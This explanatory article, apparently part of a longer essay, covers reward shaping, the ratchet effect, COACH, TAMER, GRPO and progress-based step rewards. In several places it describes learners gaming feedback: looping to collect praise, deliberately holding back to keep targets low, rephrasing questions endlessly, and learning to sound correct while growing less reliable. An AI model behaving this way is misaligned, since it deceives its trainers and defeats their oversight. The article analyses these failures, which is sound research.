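Feedback that follows the advantage does meet them, provided the owner measures the advantage against a fixed policy. In a task where the outcome of each action is certain, the advantage equals *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), which is the task's reward plus a potential-based bonus with the value *V* as the score. Rewarding improvement is therefore not a mistake in itself. Loops appear when people praise improvements fully but leave out some of the criticism that setbacks deserve.

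One way to avoid this would be to ask people how well placed the learner is now and have the program subtract each rating from the next. Ho and colleagues did not test such a system, but their participants were much better at judging the dog's current ability than its improvement. In the experiment with 37 people, the average correlation with the true figure was 0.95 for ability and 0.44 for day-to-day improvement. A rating of overall ability isn't the same as a score for each tile, however, so these results only suggest that the method is worth trying.

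The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, but not that the learner will find them quickly. For some simple learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as using the scores as the learner's initial estimates of value. Good scores then speed up learning, while bad ones mislead the learner until experience corrects them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit also depends on the learner's initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

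An animal trainer can't apply the formula exactly, because a trainer can't take back a biscuit that the dog has eaten, whereas a program's score can go down by 1. Feeding also interrupts the behaviour, as Tong and colleagues noted, so the dog's next step starts from wherever it finished eating. The mat lesson even relies on a loop, since the dog has to leave the mat for each treat and earns another by coming back. The rising criterion keeps the dog from repeatedly collecting treats for placing one paw on the mat, because one paw soon stops earning them.

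### Holding back to keep the target low

A rising criterion prevents that loop, but a learner that can anticipate it has a reason to perform below its ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A manager who does well this year earns a larger reward but faces a harder target later. According to Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Soviet planners raised a factory's target after it met or exceeded its plan, which weakened the manager's incentive to do so. The problem also arises in capitalist firms.

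Suppose a worker can make either 6 or 10 chairs a month, and she would need $3 to make up for the extra effort of making 10. She gains $1 for each chair above her target and loses $1 for each chair below it. The target is 6 in the first month, and in the second it is the number she made in the first.

| Chairs in month 1 | Chairs in month 2 | Pay in month 1 | Pay in month 2 | Total after effort |
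|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | +$4 | $0 | −$2 |
| 10 | 6 | +$4 | −$4 | −$3 |
| 6 | 10 | $0 | +$4 | +$1 |
| 6 | 6 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Her best plan is to hold back in the first month and work hard in the second. If the target had stayed at 6, she would have done best by making 10 chairs each month, for a total of $2 after subtracting her effort.

The reason is the same cancellation that makes the potential-based bonus safe. If she makes *q*₁ chairs and then *q*₂, her pay is (*q*₁ − 6) + (*q*₂ − *q*₁) = *q*₂ − 6, so her first month's output doesn't affect the total. This does no harm in Ng and colleagues' method, because the learner also receives the task's ordinary reward, but the worker is paid only for improvement. Removing the penalty for falling short would create a different problem, because she could then alternate between 10 chairs and 6 and collect $4 every second month indefinitely,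 much like Fido in front of the door.

People do hold back in experiments. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a laboratory labour market in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A dog or a program usually has only one trainer, so its position is closer to that of the workers without competition.

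Animals trained on percentile schedules showed little sign of holding back. Nearly all of Galbicka and colleagues' rats lengthened their runs even though this earned them no extra food. The one rat that went back to short runs need not have been planning ahead, since short runs also took less effort and brought food sooner.

People paid to beat their own record are more likely to exploit the reward, because they can work out the rule. In Adams and colleagues' pilot trial, a participant could have earned a dollar every day by walking the same modest distance. Participants met their goals on only 58% of days, so most of them either didn't notice this or didn't use it. The 2017 trial is harder to interpret. Immediate payment added about 1,400 steps a day when the goal was fixed but hardly any when it was adaptive. A ratchet would produce this pattern, because a long walk today makes tomorrow's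 dollar harder to earn. But the groups were small, and in the larger Arizona trial immediate payment worked well with adaptive goals. A more direct test would be to explain the rule to only half of the participants and see whether they walk less than the others.

### What short-sightedness protects and what it costs

Both exploits require the learner to give up something now for more later. Fido has to take a step that earns nothing, which he will do only if γ is above 0.62. The worker has to give up a net gain of $1 in the first month, which she will do only if she values next month's money at more than a quarter of this month's. A more short-sighted worker makes 10 chairs in the first month. She makes 10 again in the second, because the $3 of effort is less than the $4 penalty. She ends up $2 worse off, and her employer gets the most chairs possible. The rats may have been short-sighted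 in the same way.

When the discount factor γ is 0, a learner considers only the feedback for its next action. Ho and colleagues noted in 2015 that such a learner behaves the same whether it treats feedback as a reward or as a message, because the action that earns the most praise is also the one the praise marks as correct. Knox and Stone's TAMER works this way, but it is still vulnerable to some kinds of bad feedback. If an owner praises steps along the path equally in both directions, as some participants did, a short-sighted dog has no reason to prefer the direction that leads to the house.

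Short-sightedness also makes the learner depend on its trainer for every step. A reward waiting inside the house has no effect on a dog that looks only one step ahead, so the owner has to give correct feedback on each action. In some tasks this isn't possible. As Randløv explains, the bicycle may fall because of a turn of the handlebars many moments earlier, and nobody may know which turn caused the fall. A program that learns only from falls has to connect its actions with distant consequences to stay upright. The same ability can also lead it to ride in circles to collect a reward again later.

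Knox and Stone later tried a version of their system that plans ahead using the feedback it has learned to predict. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, this version needs a model of how the environment responds to each action and special treatment of the point where the task ends. The end needs special treatment because people are generous with praise, so a learner that predicts more praise for every further step would lose all of it by finishing the task.

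## How learning algorithms use improvement-relative reward

A program that maximizes long-term praise can end up repeating a loop of actions that earns it. Considering only immediate praise still leaves the problem of a trainer whose standards change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* accounts for these changing standards in its learning rule by treating a person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

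Suppose a dog can respond to "spin" by standing still, turning halfway or turning the full circle, and these responses are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the dog nearly always responds the same way, the value of its situation is close to what that response is worth, and the advantages are roughly as follows.

| The dog's habit | Feedback for standing still | Feedback for a half turn | Feedback for a full turn |
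|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Half turn | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Full turn | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The preprint uses a general version of this example to show that the advantage reproduces the three strategies it takes from behaviour analysis. The first is diminishing returns, where praise for the full turn shrinks from 10 to 0 as the dog adopts it. The second is differential feedback, where a full turn earns twice as much praise as a half turn while the dog is still standing there. In the third, which the researchers call policy shaping, the half turn earns praise, then nothing, then criticism as the dog improves. They value policy shaping because it gives the learner a direction to follow at every stage, even when there are too many possible behaviours to search through. Diminishing returns save the trainer effort and remove the need for separate periods of training and use.

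A trainer would need direct access to the learner's probabilities to give exactly this feedback. In practice, the trainer estimates them by watching the learner.

### A fixed score or a push

TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, assumes that an action such as a half turn has one correct score, which more feedback will reveal. If the trainer's score for the same action changes over time, TAMER can pick the wrong action. Suppose a program last made a half turn when that earned +5, and has since made so many full turns that the trainer now gives them only +1. Its predicted score for a full turn falls towards +1, and once it drops below the +5 still predicted for a half turn, the program goes back to half turns.

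COACH belongs to a family of programs called actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each situation and works out the reward prediction error, δ, after each action. In the simple form that Najar and Chetouani describe, the actor keeps a preference *w*(*s*, *a*) for each action and changes it by

*w*(*s*, *a*) ← *w*(*s*, *a*) + βδ,

where β is a learning rate. If the critic's estimates are right, the prediction error equals the advantage on average. So if people already give feedback that resembles the advantage, the program can do without a critic, and COACH puts the person in the critic's place. Its update is

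Δθ = α *f* ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*).

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, *f* is the person's feedback and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for common actions getting feedback more often than rare ones.

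A simulated dog might stand still 90% of the time, make a half turn 8% of the time and make a full turn 2% of the time. With the type of policy and the learning rate (0.05) that the researchers used in their simulations, a single +5 for a half turn raises its probability from 8% to 12%. COACH doesn't store the 5, so a later −5 lowers the probability again without having to be reconciled with an old score.

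### When COACH converges

COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

E[*f*] = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *v*(*s*),

where E[*f*] is the average feedback for an action and *v*(*s*) is any amount that doesn't depend on the action. The amount *v*(*s*) makes no difference because it pushes every action in the same situation equally. The probabilities have to add up to one, so these pushes cancel out over many trials.

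The advantage meets the condition, with *V*(*s*) as the amount subtracted, but *Q*(*s*, *a*) also meets it with nothing subtracted. In the spinning example, where nothing follows the dog's response, a trainer could keep giving 0, 5 and 10 forever and COACH would still converge. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer rewarding improvement over rewarding quality. The argument for the advantage has to rest on how people behave, and the virtual-dog experiment only partly supports it.

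People's feedback can depart from the advantage in some ways and still meet the condition. The participants who criticised the steady dog would do COACH no harm if they would have been equally harsh about anything else it did from that square, and neither would a trainer who praises everything a little too much. COACH is less tolerant of such feedback when it uses a decaying trace, as it did on the robot, because feedback then also credits earlier actions. If a trainer is more generous in some places than in others, the program will then learn to go where the trainer is generous. Bahrpeyma also points out that the guarantee covers only local convergence, so the program may not find the best policy for the task.

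### Three learning rules and three simulated trainers

The researchers compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action. They used a larger version of the virtual dog's yard, a grid of eight by five squares. The program started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same row, but the six squares in between were forbidden. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was +5 for reaching the goal and −1 for each forbidden square. Action feedback added +1 for each step that matched the best route. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage, which the computer calculated from the program's current policy.

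The researchers ran each combination 99 times and stopped any attempt that took more than 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace |
| Action | Failed | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs timed out on all 100 attempts | Best |

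Q-learning failed with action feedback because it learned to repeat loops that earned praise instead of finishing the task. Improvement feedback already had the baseline subtracted, so Q-learning subtracted it a second time, and the signal also changed whenever the policy did. TAMER's median run suddenly became comparable to COACH's after about ten attempts, but the median does not reflect the 29% of TAMER runs that never improved.

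Each rule did well with the kind of feedback it assumes, so the simulations can't show which rule suits human trainers. They do show that performance suffers when the assumption is wrong, and that COACH with a trace handled the widest range of feedback. The simulated improvement trainer also had an advantage over any person, because it had exact access to the program's policy and made no errors.

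### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

The researchers then tried COACH on the TurtleBot, which could drive forward or backward, rotate either way, or do nothing. The trainer held a games controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot saw through a camera, and the researchers had built features by hand that told it roughly where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder were. It learned five behaviours:

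- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. The trainer gave more feedback where the behaviour needed work and less once it was right. For the back-and-forth behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and then put out both objects. The robot alternated between them without further training.

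TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two. It also kept forgetting earlier behaviours, so the trainer had to repeat feedback after teaching something new. To show why, the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for this, it drove forward.

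Suppose the rapid rewards had led TAMER to predict a total score of 10 for staying still, against 5 for driving forward. A single +1 is evidence that staying still is worth only 1, so the prediction falls and eventually drops below 5. The praise makes staying still less likely because it is lower than the predicted score. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. TAMER is more like an animal in this respect, since Crespi's rats also slowed down when their food was reduced.

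These were informal tests. One of the paper's authors did all the training, knew how both programs worked, and had designed one of them. The speed shows what an expert can do with COACH, and the constructed example is good evidence of TAMER's weakness, but neither shows how a novice would fare.

### COACH with a neural network

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-built features with a neural network that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. The program, Deep COACH, had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room in one task and patrol the room's edge clockwise in another. Two of the authors trained it in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. They slowed the game to give themselves time to react, and the network had learned to compress images of the room before training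 began.

The original COACH failed at both tasks. It sometimes settled on repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned to reach the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour visibly changed. On patrol it stopped often, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also forgot, but it nearly always recovered after a few more updates.

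The trainers gave less feedback as the program improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But most of it was criticism of wrong actions early in training, which fits the advantage poorly. Deep COACH always took its most probable action, so the trainers mainly saw its usual behaviour, and the advantage of that behaviour should be near zero because it is measured against the learner's current policy. The trainers seem to have compared the program with the behaviour they wanted. The paper even describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against "the trainer's desired policy" rather than the learner's current one.

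*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) extends Deep COACH to trainers who make mistakes and still treats each +1 or −1 as an estimate of the advantage. Ji and Chen describe an earlier system, GUIDE, that returns to using people's continuous ratings directly as reward and did better in difficult visual tasks. GUIDE also learns to predict the ratings so that training can continue after the person leaves. Predicting people's ratings is an idea from TAMER, and it has had more influence than COACH's approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names TAMER as one of the first systems to resemble the modern method of training language models, in which a model of human judgement supplies the reward.

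### When the trainer says nothing

COACH differs most from an animal in how it responds when the trainer gives no feedback. If the feedback *f* is zero, the update is zero and the policy does not change, whereas an animal's behaviour weakens when a trainer withholds food.

The designers of COACH consider this a strength, because a trainer can stop giving feedback once the robot behaves well, and the robot will carry on. But it also changes what happens when a trainer raises the criterion. Suppose a program makes a half turn on 99% of trials and a full turn on 1%, and its trainer starts to click only for full turns. On 99 trials in 100, the program's behaviour would not change. A dog would lose some of its half turns to extinction, and its behaviour would become more variable, as that of Eckerman's pigeons did, so it might make a full turn sooner. The dog might also stop turning altogether,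 which is not a risk for the program.

A trainer can criticise the half turn instead, but COACH's formula makes criticism weak against a strong habit. With the policies in the simulations, feedback *f* changes the preference for an action by α *f* (1 − π), where π is the action's current probability. The same criticism therefore changes the preference for an action with a probability of 99% only a fiftieth as much as for one with a probability of 50%. This may partly explain why the original COACH got stuck in Minecraft, although Arumugam and colleagues suspect the cause was the way it mapped complex images directly onto a few actions. Deep COACH includes a bonus that keeps the probabilities closer to even, so a few pieces of feedback can change its behaviour.

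COACH avoids extinction because its critic has been removed. Restoring the critic would make the program more like the dog. After many clicks the critic would predict another, so silence would produce a negative prediction error and the half turn would weaken.

### Scoring an answer against the model's other answers

Developers of language models also use advantages, but they don't ask people to supply them. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. *RISE-RL* (2026) gives the standard formula,

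*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The group's average estimates the value of the model's current policy on that question.

Without the division, a group of eight attempts reproduces the spinning example almost exactly. When seven attempts score 0 and one scores 5, the average is 0.6 and the attempt that scored 5 gets +4.4. When all eight score 5, each gets 0. When seven score 10 and one scores 5, the attempt that scored 5 gets −4.4. The half turn scores 5 in all three cases, so the scoring doesn't have to track the learner's improvement or become stricter.

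A percentile schedule also sets its baseline from the learner's own record, but it has to use past attempts, which may be out of date. A language model, unlike a dog, can make all its attempts with the same policy. Subtracting the group average also protects against a scorer whose standards drift slowly. If a rater starts scoring every answer two points lower, the average also falls by two points and the advantages stay the same.

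*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) applies the method to programs that carry out simulated scientific research, with eight attempts at each task and no division by the standard deviation. The average reward during training rose from 0.20 at the first update to 0.61 at the sixteenth. The advantages add up to zero in every group, so developers have to keep the absolute scores to see whether the model is improving.

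*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO's distinctive feature. This division changes how much each question counts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of eight answers are correct, the division raises each correct answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1. If only one is correct, its advantage rises from 0.88 to about 2.6. A rare success therefore gets an even larger push than it would without the division.

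The method learns nothing from a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since every answer then earns exactly the average reward. An animal trainer has the same problem with a criterion that the animal always meets or never meets. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which describes models trained for operations research, tested several remedies. One replaced the average with a small positive number whenever no attempt succeeded, so that every failure counted as worse than the baseline. The developers ultimately kept the ordinary group average, but combined it with different rewards for different degrees of failure. A nearly correct program can then earn more than a hopeless one even when neither solves the problem. This is close to rewarding approximations, because the same near miss will earn less than the average once the model starts to succeed.

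GRPO can also reduce the variety that it depends on. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* explains that the usual limits on the size of an update restrict unlikely word choices more than likely ones, so the model's answers can become increasingly alike. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. It therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

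The main alternative is a critic, a second network that learns to predict how well the model will do from each point in its answer. The older method PPO usually uses one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the critic is often about as large as the model itself, which makes training much more expensive. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), open-source developers largely gave up critics after GRPO produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but researchers have recently reported strong results with critics again. The better choice depends partly on the type of task and on how many answers go into each update, and researchers don't yet understand well how these factors combine.

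### Rewarding a step for progress

Rewarding each step would assign credit more precisely than giving the whole answer a single score. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. If the chance is 30% before a step and 50% after it, the step has made 20 percentage points of progress. The absolute chance would be a poor reward, because it can be higher after a bad step in a promising solution than after a good step in a weak one.

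It matters whose chance of success the reward measures. Using the model's own adds nothing. Ordinary training already pushes each step according to *Q*, its expected outcome under the current policy. Adding α times the model's own advantage gives

*Q* + α(*Q* − *V*) = (1 + α)*Q* − α*V*.

The last term is the same for every possible step, so it drops out for the reason given in COACH's convergence condition. The model's updates have the same direction as before but are larger.

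Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call a prover. One kind of prover completes the solution several times and succeeds if any of the attempts is correct. The table shows how much progress would be measured with each of three provers for a step that raised the model's own chance of success from 10% to 20%.

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
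|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Best of 4 attempts | 34% | 59% | +25 points |
| Best of 32 attempts | 97% | 99.9% | +3 points |

If a prover nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its success rate can't be used to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. In the researchers' tests with Google's Gemma 2 models on mathematics problems, a prover with four attempts guided the search for solutions better than one with two or 32. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for itself and for a larger model, even though both learners soon overtook it. An evaluator doesn't have to be better than the learner, as long as its chance of success changes when the learner takes a useful step.

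Over a whole solution, the changes in a prover's chance of success add up to the final outcome minus its chance at the start, much as a potential-based bonus cancels around a loop. Crediting each step with all the changes that followed would therefore give the model no information beyond the final outcome. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so a step that raises the prover's chance is rewarded even when the solution later goes wrong.

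Training with these rewards raised the models' accuracy by more than 6% over training on outcomes alone and was five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved results by only 1–2%. Rewarding steps instead by a strong prover's absolute chance of success led the models to rephrase the question over and over and never solve it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach the learner to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a test in which models trained to judge steps did worse than ordinary language models when the problems differed from their training data. The paper's own method uses a general-purpose model, with no special training, to judge each step of an agent's work, and adds the result to the advantage from the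 group. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extracts what it calls a "progress advantage" from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, so developers don't have to train a separate judge. This signal outperformed existing reward models at tasks such as choosing between attempts and finding where an agent went wrong.

### Do comparisons measure advantage?

Step rewards and group averages work best when a program can check the answer. For many other tasks, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a model to predict those preferences. The raters usually see only the two outputs and not how the learner performed earlier, so they cannot reward improvement over time.

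Researchers have nevertheless read these preferences as advantages. The usual assumption is that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give an example where this seems wrong. Two short paths each cost a learner two points, but one follows the best route while the other leaves the learner four points worse off than it could have been. Most people would prefer the first, though both have earned the same so far. Knox and colleagues' model makes the probability of preferring path 1 to path 2

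σ(Σ*A*\*(path 1) − Σ*A*\*(path 2)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability and *A*\* is the optimal advantage, *Q*\* − *V*\*, added up over the steps of each path. They report that in earlier work this model fitted real people's preferences better than the usual one.

The optimal advantage, marked with asterisks, compares an action with the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. In the spinning example, it is −10 for standing still, −5 for a half turn and 0 for a full turn. These values don't depend on what the dog usually does, so the value of a half turn never becomes positive, and it doesn't fall as the dog improves.

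However, when a rater compares two outputs for the same prompt, the baseline doesn't affect which one they prefer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the value of the starting point cancels out. A rater who prefers a half turn to standing still by five points will do so whether they measure both against a perfect spin, the dog's usual behavior or nothing. Comparisons therefore avoid the problem that shifting standards cause for TAMER's scores, but they also can't reveal which standard the rater used.

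Whether the scores are interpreted as rewards or as optimal advantages matters more in a conversation with several turns. Developers usually train a language model to give the reply with the highest predicted score and ignore the rest of the conversation, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a good reply may lead to a better conversation later, but it is correct if they are optimal advantages, which already include the future consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that the method may work well because it is learning advantages by accident.

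The mistake can still do damage when a program plans ahead with the learned scores. True optimal advantages are safe to use as rewards because the best action in every situation scores zero, so no loop can earn more than that. Learned estimates contain errors, and if these give some loop a positive total, the program never finishes its task. If every loop has a negative total, the program ends the task as early as it can, even when it should continue. Planning with the scores and simply taking the highest-scoring action performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, and this explanation correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The simulated raters were designed to follow the optimal advantage, so the runs test the consequences of the mistake, not whether people judge this way.

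*SP3O* (2026) objects that the model requires raters to know or be able to estimate the advantage of each action. It proposes the weaker assumption that raters understand what tends to happen under the policy they are judging. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that the optimal advantage assumes the learner will act perfectly from now on, but a risky shortcut in a proof may be the best step for a learner that can complete it and a poor one for a learner that can't. The paper replaces *Q*\* with *Q*^π, the total reward that the policy behind the behaviour would go on to earn, and labels each preference with that policy.

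Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge a half-finished line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. Their method improved results on mathematics benchmarks and datasets of human preferences, which shows that the formula is useful for training but is weaker evidence about how raters think. The learner's current behaviour again affects how feedback is interpreted, because the method considers what the learner is likely to do next. But the method still compares the model with the best possible policy, so a model that has just improved from terrible to mediocre gets no credit for the change.
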